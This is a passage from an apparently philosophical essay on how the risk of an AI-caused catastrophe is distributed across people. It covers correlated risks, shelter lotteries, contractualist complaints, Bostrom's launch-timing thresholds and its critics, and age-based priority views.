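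Their example has eight equally likely states. Ann dies in four of them and Ben in two, independently of each other. A policy then equalises their risks so that each dies in three. The policy's effect on the death toll depends on which states those are.

| Arrangement | Ann's risk | Ben's risk | Neither dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal and independent | 4/8 | 2/8 | 3/8 | 4/8 | 1/8 |
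| Equal, never die together | 3/8 | 3/8 | 2/8 | 6/8 | 0 |
| Equal, die together in one state | 3/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 4/8 | 1/8 |
| Equal, always die together | 3/8 | 3/8 | 5/8 | 0 | 3/8 |

Equalising the risks can thus make the death toll less or more catastrophic, or leave it unchanged. Bernard and colleagues show that Keeney's conflict remains if the correlation between the two risks stays the same or rises. A policy avoids the conflict only if it makes Ann and Ben sufficiently less likely to die together.

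Some technologies make people's risks both more equal and more correlated. Bernard and colleagues imagine a car navigation system that makes up for differences in driving skill, so that good and bad drivers face more similar risks. A software bug could then crash every car on the same day.

They also prove that, for any given set of individual risks, the most catastrophic distribution puts as many deaths as possible into the same states of the world. If everyone's risk is equal, either everyone dies or nobody does. A shared gamble with extinction therefore gives people equal chances in the way a catastrophe-averse official would most want to avoid. A lottery could give everyone the same chance of death while making the number of deaths far more predictable.

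### How many others one dies with

Gajdos and colleagues argue that, besides individual risks and death tolls, it can matter how many others a person dies with. They call this a concern for shared destinies. Some people think death is easier to face in company, so an army might send soldiers on patrol together instead of separately, even if each soldier's risk and the probability of each death toll were the same.

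To isolate this concern, Gajdos and colleagues describe a factory with five workers and four shifts. Each shift has a 1/8 chance of an accident that kills everyone present, and there is never more than one accident. Under one schedule, one worker is alone in two shifts, so she has a 1/4 chance of dying alone, and nobody else can die alone. Under the other, two colleagues move from another worker's shift to one of hers, leaving him alone in his. She and the worker left behind each have a 1/8 chance of dying alone. Each worker's overall risk of death is the same under both schedules, and both have a 1/4 chance of one death and a 1/4 chance of three. Gajdos and colleagues prefer the second schedule because it spreads the risk of dying alone more evenly.

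This adds a possible complaint about how a risk is distributed, but nobody could make it about universal death, because everyone would die with the same number of other people. Even an evaluator who takes shared fates into account will find no difference between one person's position and another's.

### What people choose in surveys

Survey researchers have asked people to make choices like the skipper's. In *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, Hammerton and colleagues (1982) compared the certain death of one unidentified person in a group with an independent risk of death for everyone in it. According to Rheinberger and Treich, the group had 100 members, each with a 1/100 risk, and 100 of the 118 people surveyed (85%) approved of sacrificing one person. But when Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin repeated the question in 1988, 42 of 53 people (79%) chose the independent risks.

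The question is also ambiguous about fairness. If chance picks the victim, everyone has a 1/100 risk in both cases, and people are choosing only between a fixed and a variable death toll. If they imagine that one person is already doomed, they are also choosing between unequal and equal chances.

Another question from Keller and Sarin is more informative. A disease threatens 100 islanders, and a health officer has enough serum to give either a low dose to all of them or a higher dose to the 50 who live in the north. If everyone gets the low dose, each islander has a 10% risk of death. If only the northerners are treated, their risk is 5% and the 50 southerners' risk is 15%. The expected number of deaths is ten either way, and 52 of the 53 people chose equal doses.

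Rheinberger and Treich count this as evidence against catastrophe aversion, because the death toll varies more with equal doses. But the risks are all independent, so the difference is tiny: the standard deviation of the death toll is 3.00 with equal doses and about 2.96 with unequal ones. That is unlikely to have influenced anyone's answer. The near-unanimous result is much better evidence that people dislike unequal chances, especially since respondents' choices almost perfectly matched their judgements about which option was fairer.

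Bian and Keller (1999), in *Chinese and Americans Agree on What Is Fair*, surveyed Chinese students and junior professionals and compared their answers with those of Keller and Sarin's American respondents. The two groups had similar views about fairness, but only the Americans made choices that matched those views. People can therefore recognise a distribution as fairer and still decide that something else matters more.

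In 1995 Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths on the London Underground would be worse in a single accident or in separate accidents. Of these, 67% thought separate accidents were worse, and only 20% thought a single accident was. In an earlier study by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, at least 70% chose a gamble over a fixed number of deaths that were sure to happen, in every version of the question.

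The wording of the question has a large effect on which option people choose. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One would definitely save 200 people, and the other had a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody. When they described the results as lives saved, 72% preferred the certain result, but 78% preferred the gamble when they described the same results as deaths. James Druckman later mentioned both the deaths and the survivors, and 43% chose the certain result.

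Rheinberger and Treich tabulate 19 sets of results. People preferred the more catastrophic option in 13 of them and the less catastrophic one in three, and the other three were mixed. But the choices were hypothetical, most involved fewer than 1,000 people, and the wider society would have survived even the worst outcomes. Preferring one large train crash to 30 small ones therefore does not show that someone would risk everyone alive to avoid a smaller but certain loss.

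### A catastrophe that some people survive

An AI catastrophe might not kill everyone. Some people might have shelters with their own food and air, and a group that controlled the AI system might be able to protect itself. If a catastrophe would kill 90% of humanity and each person were equally likely to be among the other 10%, the outcomes would be unequal but everyone would have had the same chance. People could complain about unequal chances if some were better placed to survive beforehand.

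Suppose there is a 1% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone who is not in a working shelter. Of the 8 billion people alive, 1%, or 80 million, own places in shelters. There is a 50% chance that all the shelters work and a 50% chance that none do. People with places have a 0.5% risk of death, while the other 7.92 billion have a 1% risk. The expected number of deaths is 400,000 among people with places and 79.2 million among everyone else, or 79.6 million in total.

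People without shelters can now complain that their risk is twice as high as the owners'. Destroying the shelters would remove this inequality by giving everyone a 1% risk again, but it would make nobody safer. The expected death toll would rise by 400,000, and the chance that everyone dies would double from 0.5% to 1%. This would be a case of levelling down, which on Broome's theory improves fairness but can still be wrong overall.

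Some people seem willing to accept greater risk for the sake of equality. Cropper, Krupnick and Raich (2016), in *Preferences for Equality in Environmental Outcomes*, asked people to choose between programmes that distributed health risks differently. About 30% always preferred equal risks, even if unequal risks made everyone better off. The national internet survey had more than 900 completed responses, according to Resources for the Future's *A Key Public Concern about Risk Reduction Policies*. It covered risks of cancer and lung disease rather than extinction, and some respondents may have suspected that an unequal programme resulted from discrimination. Still, the answers suggest that a substantial minority might support closing the shelters.

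This seems unlikely to make the risk less objectionable to a person without a shelter, who would lose only her comparative complaint. The former owners would have a new complaint, because somebody had doubled their risk without helping anyone.

Better remedies would keep the protection and share it. Stefánsson's *In defence of Pigou-Dalton for chances* argues that if we can raise either of two people's chances of survival by the same amount, and they are alike in other morally relevant ways, we should help the one more likely to die. In his example, Ahmed has a 50% chance of surviving the year and Bogart has about 67%. If we can add ten percentage points to either chance, we should add them to Ahmed's. This is a reason to direct protection towards people who lack it, but not to destroy protection that can't go to anyone else, since that would raise no one's chance.

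Officials could allocate the 80 million shelter places by lottery. Before the draw, each person would have a 1% chance of a place, so their total risk would be 0.01 × 0.5% + 0.99 × 1% = 0.995%. Suppose instead that the money for the shelters could pay for safety work that reduced the probability of the catastrophe from 1% to 0.995%.

| Policy | Risk for the 80 million owners | Risk for everyone else | Expected deaths | Chance that everyone dies |
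|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shelters | 1% | 1% | 80 million | 1% |
| Owners keep their places | 0.5% | 1% | 79.6 million | 0.5% |
| Lottery for places | 0.995% | 0.995% | 79.6 million | 0.5% |
| Safety work instead | 0.995% | 0.995% | 79.6 million | 0.995% |

Compared with leaving the shelter places to their owners, the safety work gives everyone an equal chance of survival without raising the expected death toll, but it nearly doubles the chance that everyone dies. The lottery avoids this conflict, which is Keeney's again, much as drawing lots for the lifeboat does. Everyone has the same chance beforehand, and some people will survive if the shelters work.

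People without shelters therefore have a legitimate complaint if the owners could have shared the places and refused. A fair lottery for the shelters would settle that complaint, but each person has little at stake in it. The lottery would reduce her risk from 1% to 0.995%. This reduction of one in 20,000 is only 1/200 of the risk that the catastrophe poses to her.

The owners' safety may also put other people in danger. Suppose the owners decide how carefully to develop the AI system, and take more risks because they expect to survive. If losing their shelters would make them careful enough to reduce the probability of catastrophe from 1% to below 0.995%, closing the shelters would lower the expected death toll. Closing them would then save other people's lives, so it would no longer be levelling down. If a group instead uses an AI system it controls to kill everybody else, the victims'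 main objection is to being killed, rather than to the group's better chance of survival. Giving the killers the same risk as their victims would not answer that objection.

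## Complaints about the size of the risk

A lottery for the shelter places would leave each person with a 0.995% risk of death. If someone objects to that risk as well, her complaint is non-comparative. She can test it using only her own row of the table, by comparing her prospects if somebody takes the gamble with her prospects if nobody does. The strength of her complaint depends on how she might benefit from the gamble and on what the gambler could have done instead.

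### Justifying a risk to each person

Contractualism, which the philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out in 1998, is the moral theory that gives this comparison the most weight. *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, a Rethink Priorities essay on choosing between charities, explains that under this theory an act is wrong because the person doing it can't justify it to others. She can't justify it if somebody else could reasonably reject any principle that would allow it.

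Objections have to be personal, so people can't combine many small ones into a large one. Scanlon's example is Jones, a technician who is getting painful electric shocks from broadcasting equipment during the World Cup final. You can free him only by cutting off the broadcast for ten minutes. Millions of people may be watching, but the interruption would be far less bad for any one of them than the shocks are for Jones, so you should free him.

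Jones is certain to suffer, whereas many people who face a risk come to no harm. Ex ante contractualists therefore measure a person's complaint by how much the act lowers her expected well-being. Rethink Priorities credits the philosopher Johann Frick with pointing out that this approach can justify mass vaccination. Suppose a disease would kill one child in 1,000, and a vaccine prevents the disease but kills one child in a million. If ten million children get the vaccine, it will kill about ten of them. But before anyone knows which children will die, each child is more likely to survive with the vaccine than without it, so nobody can object to it on any particular child's behalf.

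When everyone faces the same prospect, the size of each person's complaint against the act is the same, namely their expected well-being without the act minus their expected well-being with it. If this difference is positive, everyone has a complaint against the act and nobody has one against refraining, so anyone can reject a principle that allows the act. If it is negative, everyone would have a complaint against refraining, and nobody can reject the principle on these grounds.

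The number of people at risk makes no difference to this result. A pointless 1% risk of death gives each passenger in Häggström's taxi as strong a complaint as it would give each of 8 billion people. Some readers will think this leaves out much of what is bad about extinction. Suppose a charity could fund a project to deflect asteroids that would cut everyone's risk of death by one in a billion. The project would save eight lives on average, but no one would gain more than that one-in-a-billion reduction. Rethink Priorities argues that a contractualist should spend the money on malaria nets instead, because some of the people who get them have far more to gain.

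The risks that most AI forecasters discuss are large enough to avoid this problem. For someone with 40 years left to live, a 1% risk of immediate death reduces life expectancy by almost five months, and a 20% risk reduces it by eight years.

### What a contractualist can object to

The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considers four reasons for thinking that human extinction would be wrong. It would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, bring pain or death to people who already exist, and cause psychological trauma. She argues that contractualists can accept only the last two reasons.

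No one can object on behalf of the unborn, because a merely possible person has no claim to a justification. Finneron-Burns points out that if possible people could complain about not existing, we would be acting wrongly whenever we weren't creating a child. Even a couple who had as many children as they could would wrong the thousands of others they might have conceived instead. The end of civilisation isn't a burden on any particular person either, though people now alive may suffer from knowing it is coming.

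That still leaves a very strong objection to being killed. Finneron-Burns discusses a character in a Margaret Atwood novel who sets out to exterminate humanity to protect the environment. Even if he needs to protect nature to lead a fulfilling life, she thinks his victims' reasons not to be killed must outweigh his reason to kill them. But she adds that other reasons can sometimes outweigh an objection to being killed, as in self-defence.

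When everyone shares a gamble, the strongest reason against a victim's complaint may come from her own interests. AI might kill her, but she will eventually die without it too, and AI might postpone her death by a long time.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) bases his argument only on the interests of people who already exist. Critics have compared developing superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom compares it instead to risky surgery for a heart patient who will otherwise die within months. Refusing the operation wouldn't make the patient safe, as putting down the gun would for someone playing Russian roulette. Refusing superintelligence wouldn't make humanity safe either, since about 170,000 people die every day.

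His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Let L₀ be the average person's remaining life expectancy without it, L₁ her life expectancy if the launch succeeds, and x the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises her life expectancy if

(1 − x)L₁ > L₀

which is the same as

x < 1 − L₀/L₁

Bostrom sets L₀ at 40 years, roughly the gap between global life expectancy at birth and the median age. For L₁, he supposes new medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. This gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years and a threshold of 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If life after a successful launch were also twice as good, the two thresholds would be 98.6% and 66.7%.

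At a risk just below the threshold, launching raises life expectancy because, in the average, a tiny chance of an enormous gain outweighs near-certain death. With a 96% risk, for example, life expectancy rises from 40 years to 56, although everyone will almost certainly die on the day of the launch.

Surgery also differs from a launch in how correlated the risk is across people. Surgeons know how dangerous an operation is from performing it on earlier patients, and a nervous patient can wait to see how others do. If a failed launch would kill everyone, nobody can learn from watching someone else go first.

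### How much the extra years are worth

The 97% figure depends on counting a year of life a thousand years from now as much as next year. Bostrom relaxes this assumption in two ways. He allows people to discount the future, caring less about a benefit simply because it is further away. He also allows for a kind of risk aversion, in which each extra year is worth less the more years a person already has. He notes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. In his medium case, he raises the total number of discounted years to the power of 0.74, so a life twice as long is only about 1.67 times as good. Someone with this attitude needs at least a 60% chance of winning to take the bet.

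Bostrom uses these assumptions mainly to calculate when to launch, but his formulas also imply new go/no-go thresholds:

| Assumptions | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching |
|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 97% |
| Risk aversion | 93% |
| 3% annual discount | 44% |
| 3% annual discount and risk aversion | 35% |
| 3% annual discount, life twice as good after launch | 72% |
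| 3% annual discount, life twice as good after launch, and risk aversion | 61% |

Discounting has the larger effect because it greatly reduces the value of a longer life. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, while one of 40 years is worth about 18.

The exponent of 0.74 comes from health economics, where researchers study choices very different from one about a life of 1,400 years. A person can instead ask herself how much better the long life would be than the life she expects now. If she thinks it would be twice as good, she should accept a risk of at most 50%. If she thinks it would be only 10% better, her limit is about 9%.

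### Launching now or launching later

A patient who is told that an operation today is better than no operation will probably ask whether it would be safer to wait. The go/no-go threshold can't be used to answer that question. Suppose that the risk of a launch is 20% now, that safety work would halve it every two years, and that 2.5% of people die each year, the constant rate that corresponds to a life expectancy of 40 years.

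| Years of waiting | Risk at launch | Chance of being alive at launch | Chance of living to see a safe launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 100% | 80% |
| 1 | 14.1% | 97.5% | 83.7% |
| 2 | 10% | 95.1% | 85.6% |
| 3 | 7.1% | 92.7% | 86.1% |
| 4 | 5% | 90.4% | 85.9% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 77.6% | 77.1% |

Launching now easily passes the 97% test, but waiting two years would raise the average person's chance of living to see a safe launch from 80% to about 86%. Her life expectancy would rise from 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 years to about 1,200. If the developer could have waited, she can complain that launching now took about 80 years off her life expectancy. Waiting ten years would also hurt her prospects, because she would be more likely to die of something else in the meantime.

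Most of Bostrom's paper is about this choice, and his own timing model favours delay in the example. The best time to launch is when a little more waiting would cost as much through ordinary deaths as it would gain through safety. If m₀ is the annual death rate before the launch, m₁ the rate afterwards and r the continuous rate at which safety work reduces the risk, that point comes when the risk has fallen to

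(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

In the example this is 6.5%, which takes about 3.2 years to reach. The best wait he calculates depends on how fast safety work lowers the risk. If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait is about eight months when the risk falls by 10% a year, and 2.6 years when it falls by 50% a year. Adding a 3% discount rate lengthens the eight-month wait to 2.6 years. If the risk starts at 5% and falls by 10% a year, the best choice is to launch immediately, with or without the discount.

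The model probably exaggerates how many people would die during a short wait. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of the world's population. The model assumes a constant 2.5% a year, which gives the right average lifespan but brings forward deaths that will mostly happen in old age. At 0.8% a year, the average person has an 89% chance of living to see a safe launch after a two-year wait, and the best wait is about six years instead of three. Old, sick and poor people may still have reason to want an earlier launch, as Bostrom notes.

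Waiting helps only if it makes the launch safer. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. He therefore suggests moving quickly until that point and then pausing, often for a few months or years, before full deployment. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* gives a reason to pause earlier.

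In a scenario from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the accumulated hazard while the lab waits and reduces the hazard accumulated afterwards by 0.201. The early pause adds little risk because the lab's existing system is not very dangerous. If the pause begins after month 12.8, it raises the total risk. If researchers learn nothing during a pause, it only prolongs people's exposure, unless the lab's growing computing power lets it catch up afterwards. Someone who complains that a developer launched too early therefore needs to explain what the extra time would have achieved.

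### What people want besides a long life

Bostrom measures how long and how well people would live. In his reply, *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that most people's preferences are quite different. He imagines asking an average person what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 she would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He expects her to reject even 1% and find the question crazy. Someone could answer that people are confused and would, on reflection, want what the model assumes. Häggström calls this a kind of paternalism, and he won't accept it when it means a 95% chance that everyone dies. Bostrom's basic timing model does favour an immediate launch at a 95% risk if safety work is making no progress. Häggström also criticises Bostrom's paper for ignoring future generations and not mentioning consent.

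Häggström has no survey to support his guess, and even if people did refuse a 1% risk, that wouldn't show what they think of long lives. If they were judging lifespan alone, refusing would mean they thought a thousand years was barely better than 40. It seems more likely that they would doubt the offer or care about things besides their own lifespan.

Jan Kulveit listed some of those other things in a forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*: people want their children to have happy lives, they want the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one, and that AI could help people understand the world. He thought the wish for the world not to end belonged in a separate analysis of extinction risk, which he had not done. He also said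 that he regards the interests of existing people as only one part of ethics, though one worth working out on its own.

Postponing that analysis leaves a gap even in an argument about existing people, because they are the ones who have the wish. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economic study of how the risks of individual death and extinction affect people's patience, notes that people can partly hedge against their own deaths by having children, but not against extinction. A mother who dies in heart surgery is survived by her children, but in a universal catastrophe they die too. Even if the two events are equally likely to kill her, she would consider the catastrophe much worse, and a formula based on her life expectancy treats them as the same.

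Even modest concern for the future can greatly change the best launch date. Another participant in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the basic model with a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year. In this version, someone who cares only about her own lifespan should wait eight months, which gives her a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If she would give up a tenth of that for future generations, she can wait 11 years, by which time the risk is about 6%.

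Oliver Habryka objected more broadly to leaving out future people. He argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have risked everything for a small chance of immortality. He also thought almost any politician would regard universal infertility as a catastrophe, even if everyone now alive could live out a happy life. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people in the distant future, so a theory that counts only existing people describes their behaviour better than one that counts present and future people equally. Both may be right, since someone can care much less about future people than about her neighbours and still be horrified that there might be none.

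### Fates worse than death and other ways to live longer

The model also assumes that nothing worse than death can happen. The commenter cousin_it thought a near miss was more likely to leave many people in inescapable servitude to whoever controlled the AI. Another commenter replied that the economic motive for servitude disappears once machines do everything better, though this would not prevent cruelty. If failure would be as bad as success would be good, the threshold falls from 97% to about 49%.

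Several participants thought Bostrom had neglected other routes to a long life. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a reason to wait. In his example, people become confident that medicine will cut age-related decline by 90% within five years. Fewer of them would then die during a 50-year wait for a safe launch than during a ten-year wait now. But he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, so his main results don't show whether a breakthrough is worth waiting for.

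One objection concerns the difference between Split and Joint. Suppose that, instead of taking a 97% chance of killing everyone, somebody kills 97% of people at random and gives the other 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Each person's life expectancy is 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years either way. The commenter who proposed this thought the killing was plainly horrible and the shared gamble even worse, because the gamble would probably leave nobody to carry on.

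In reply, Bostrom said that the model shows only when a launch increases life expectancy, and that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" would be misleading. He added that killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that the random killing would produce very unequal outcomes. That inequality is an extra reason to object to the random killing, but its absence from the shared gamble doesn't improve anyone's prospects. An ex ante contractualist who looks only at life expectancy must treat the killing and the gamble as equally easy to justify, which counts against relying on life expectancy alone.

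### The Faust parameter and repeated risks

In 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of human extinction that a person would accept for the sake of advanced AI. He put his own at 2%. He would not think a smaller risk was reason enough to stop AI development, since other things also threaten humanity and AI might help with them. Häggström, who discusses the proposal, doesn't give his own figure but says it is far below the current risk, which he puts at more than 10%. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a system.

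People with the same odds and the same life expectancy can still have different Faust parameters. Aaronson would accept a 1% risk, but someone whose limit is 0.1% would not. So the result that either everyone or no one can reject an act holds only if people value the possible outcomes alike and face the same chances.

Häggström also warns against applying the limit separately to each new AI model. If a 2% risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it would seem to be acceptable for GPT-6, GPT-7 and every rival company's models as well. With n releases, each carrying a risk p if humanity has survived the earlier ones, the probability of catastrophe is

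1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 35 releases carries a 2% risk of extinction, the total risk is 1 − 0.98³⁵, or about 51%. To keep the total at 2%, each release could carry a risk of only about 0.06%, or one in 1,700. A total of 51% is still below the 97% threshold, but above the 44% threshold that comes from discounting the future at 3% a year.

The calculation assumes that each release carries an independent 2% risk. But risks can be correlated across releases as well as across people. Suppose there is a 2% chance that all developers' training methods share a flaw that makes any advanced system deadly. The first advanced system would then either kill everyone or show that the flaw doesn't exist, and the total risk would remain 2% however many releases followed. In practice, a safe release is probably some reassurance about the next one, but less if the next system is much more capable. In any case,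 Aaronson isn't committed to the 51% figure, because his limit applies to AI development as a whole.

Contractualists can deal naturally with repeated risks because they test principles rather than single acts. A principle that allows one developer to take a 2% risk for the benefits of a new model allows every developer to do so with every model. A person who could accept the risk once can still reasonably reject that principle.

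### Unfairness or wrongful harm

Suppose a developer launches at a 20% risk of extinction when waiting two years would have halved the risk. Everyone loses about 80 years of life expectancy and has the same complaint. Ann would have lost the same 80 years if she were the only person alive, so her complaint is about wrongful harm to her rather than comparative unfairness. Hooker could still call the launch unfair in his absolute sense, because the developer has not given Ann what it owed her.

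Under contractualism, Ann can reasonably reject a principle only if nobody has a stronger objection to the alternatives. This comparison determines whether her complaint succeeds, but the complaint itself is not about the comparison. For example, Jones complains about the electric shocks, and his complaint succeeds because the viewers have much less at stake. In a perfectly shared gamble, nobody has much less at stake than the others.

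Ann's complaint is that the developer wrongly endangered her, and she has it from the moment of the launch, whatever happens next. If the gamble succeeds, everyone is alive and perhaps much better off, so it is hard to say whom the developer has harmed. But Ann can still complain, just as the taxi driver's passengers can be angry that he risked their lives to save five minutes, even if he jumps the gap without permission and lands safely. She would not have this complaint if launching gave her a better prospect than any available alternative, though she might still object that nobody had asked her.

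## Equal odds of death with unequal stakes and unequal gains

In the last example, launching too early lowered everyone's life expectancy from about 1,200 years to 1,120. The loss was the same for everyone only because each person in the model is average, with 40 years left to live without AI. Real people have very different amounts of life left, so a catastrophe that killed everyone on the same day would take a few years from some and most of a lifetime from others. A success would also help some more than others.

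### Five years left or seventy

Suppose a launch of superintelligence has a 30% chance of killing everyone and otherwise adds 20 years to every life. Ann is 80 and has 5 years left. She would have 25 if the launch succeeded, so the launch raises her life expectancy from 5 years to 0.7 × 25 = 17.5. Ben is 15 and has 70 years left. He would have 90 after a success, so his life expectancy falls from 70 years to 0.7 × 90 = 63. The launch raises life expectancy for people with less than about 47 years left and lowers it for those with more.

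Bostrom works out the highest acceptable risk for someone with 40 years left. The other rows below extend his model to other remaining lifespans, using the same formula. The last column discounts future years at 3%, assuming a constant death rate for each person.

| Years left without AI | Highest acceptable risk if AI adds 20 years | If AI brings a life expectancy of 1,400 years | 1,400 years, with a 3% annual discount |
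|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 99.6% | 87% |
| 40 | 33% | 97% | 44% |
| 70 | 22% | 95% | 31% |

If the prize is 1,400 undiscounted years, age hardly matters, because anyone's remaining lifespan is tiny by comparison. In the other two columns, Ann and Ben disagree about a wide range of risks. But their disagreement depends on how AI would lengthen lives. If AI extended everyone's remaining life by 50%, giving Ann 7.5 years and Ben 105, everyone's limit would be 33%.

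### Why people's interests conflict again

Ann and Ben still live or die together on the day of the launch, so neither survives at the other's expense. But at a 30% risk Ann wants the launch and Ben doesn't, so whoever decides must disappoint one of them. Epstein and Segal's condition for tossing a coin could apply to this conflict over which option to choose, whereas it had no cases to apply to when everyone ranked the options alike.

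They also disagree about waiting. In the earlier example, the risk of a launch is 20% now and halves every two years. Someone with a 20% chance of dying in any given year has about five years left, while a healthy 20-year-old has an annual risk of about 0.07%.

| Wait before launch | Older person's chance of living to see a safe launch | 20-year-old's chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| Two years | 58% | 90% |
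| Ten years | 11% | 99% |

A two-year delay lowers the older person's chances by 22 percentage points and raises the younger person's by 10. Serious illness has the same effect as old age, because a sick person may not live long enough to benefit from better odds.

Poverty matters for a different reason, which is that poor people have less to lose and more to gain. Suppose two people each have 40 years left, and AI would add 20 years and give them both the same comfortable life. The highest risk of death worth accepting is 33% for the one who already lives that well, and 67% for the one whose present life is only half as good. Bostrom concludes that, other things equal, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure.

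Bostrom also sees a danger in leaving the decision to people who are neither very old nor very ill. They might reasonably choose to wait for decades, and a new group in the same position might then replace them and choose to wait again. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, but he worries more about delay if a single dominant company or an international body controls the date.

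### Priority for the worse off

Prioritarians give extra weight to gains for badly off people. If those people gain most from an early launch, prioritarians should want one sooner than utilitarians who count only existing people. Bostrom considers the objection that poor people might have more years to lose because poor countries have younger populations. He replies that life expectancy at birth can be over 25 years higher in the richest countries than in the poorest. The gap in average remaining years is much smaller, but people in rich countries still have more time left.

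Whether a poor person's death counts as a smaller loss depends on the moral theory used to value it. In *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, Adler (2025) simulates the value of reducing the risk of death for 25 groups of different ages and incomes. For a utilitarian, protecting a 20-year-old in the top income group is worth nearly twice as much as protecting one in the lowest, because the richer person's future contains more well-being. For an ex post prioritarian, in the milder of the two versions Adler simulates, the two are worth the same, because the extra weight given to the poorer person cancels out the smaller loss. A prioritarian can therefore accept that poor people stand to gain more from AI without treating their deaths as less serious.

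A harder problem for Bostrom's argument is deciding whether Ann or Ben is worse off. He considers four ways of counting years of life:

- **Remaining years:** people are worse off if they have less time left. Ann then gets priority, which favours an earlier launch.
- **Years already had:** people are worse off if they have lived less so far. Ben then gets priority, which favours waiting.
- **Total years:** people are worse off if their whole lives will be shorter.
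- **Full cup:** it is bad to die before about 70, but years after that add little.

The choice can reverse the verdict. Suppose Ann and Ben will both live to 85 without a launch, and the launch would again add 20 years but with a risk of about 35%. Ann then gains 11.3 expected years and Ben loses 11.3, so someone who simply adds up years is indifferent. Priority for the worse off breaks the tie, as we can see by adding the square roots of years instead.

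| What the evaluator takes the square root of | Score without a launch | Score with a launch | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's expected remaining years | 10.60 | 11.70 | Launch |
| Each person's expected total years | 18.44 | 18.40 | No launch |
| Each person's total years in each outcome | 18.44 | 17.82 | No launch |

In the first row, Ann is much worse off than Ben, with 5 years to his 70. In the second, both start at 85 years, and the launch makes them unequal. An ex post prioritarian uses the third row, which counts most heavily against the launch because a failure leaves Ben with a life of only 15 years.

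### Which years should count

Bostrom rejects the second way of counting with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have the same genetic condition, which will kill each of them at 30. One dose of a therapy would let either of them live to 50. It seems wrong that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim merely because he has lived fewer years. If anything, Bostrom thinks, the 20-year-old's claim may be stronger, since she has less time left.

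This is a good objection to counting only past years, but it doesn't support counting only remaining years. Both patients would die at 30 without the therapy, so someone who counts total years will also treat their claims as equal. *Fair innings?* (Adler, Ferranna and colleagues, 2021) quotes a thought experiment from the earlier literature that separates counting total years from counting remaining years. A drug can give ten more healthy years to either a 20-year-old or a 70-year-old, and neither will survive without it. Both have the same time left and the same amount to gain, but many people would save the 20-year-old.

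Bostrom finds it more plausible to count the total years a person will live than the years they have already had, and he argues that this still favours an earlier launch in rich countries. Young people there can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress, so on recent trends they will live longer in total than people who are old now. He estimates that people around 80 have the shortest total lifespans. He leaves the answer open for poor countries, where many infants die.

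Adler and colleagues reach a different conclusion by comparing people who differ only in age, with the same incomes and the same chance of surviving each stage of life. The older person has higher expected lifetime well-being, having already lived through years that the younger one may not reach. Adler and colleagues prove that prioritarians of both kinds should then prefer to protect the younger person whenever the two would gain equally. For an ex post prioritarian, this is because extra life counts for more when it goes to someone who has had less. If life is divided into three equal periods and valued at the square root of the number lived, a drug that gives one more period counts for √2 − √1, or about 0.41, when it goes to someone who has had one period, and √3 − √2, or about 0.32, when it goes to someone who has had two.

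Ferranna, Hammitt and Adler therefore describe the young as among the worst-off in the population when well-being is measured over a lifetime. In Adler's simulation, reducing a low-income 20-year-old's risk of death is worth 2.8 times as much to a utilitarian as reducing a low-income 60-year-old's, and 5.3 times as much to an ex post prioritarian.

Part of this disagreement is factual. Bostrom expects medical progress to lengthen young people's lives, whereas Adler and colleagues leave such progress out to isolate the effect of age. But better medicine in 2070 would not help a 15-year-old killed by an AI system this year. An ex post prioritarian gives great weight to that early death, however long the 15-year-old might otherwise have lived. Adler and colleagues study small reductions in risk rather than a gamble with large benefits, so their theorem doesn't settle whether to launch, but it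 does give a prioritarian reason for delay that competes with Bostrom's reason for speed.

### A fair innings

The philosopher John Harris gave the best-known version of the view that age matters to fairness. According to his fair innings argument, everyone should have an equal chance of reaching a reasonable age. Any years after that are a bonus, which society may withdraw if necessary to help other people reach that age.

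By this standard, a perfectly correlated risk is unequal. If the threshold for having had one's innings is age 70, and the launch has a 35% chance of killing everyone, Ann, who is already past 70, has a 100% chance of reaching the threshold whatever happens. Ben would have reached it without the launch, but now he has only a 65% chance. He and Ann are equally likely to be killed, but only he could die before having his innings. That gives him a comparative complaint even if nobody survives to be better off than he is.

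The argument doesn't always favour waiting. A 40-year-old with a fatal illness won't reach 70 without a cure, so an early launch might be her only chance. A threshold at 70 would also treat a 69-year-old very differently from a 71-year-old. Adler and colleagues replace the threshold with a priority for younger people that falls gradually with age.

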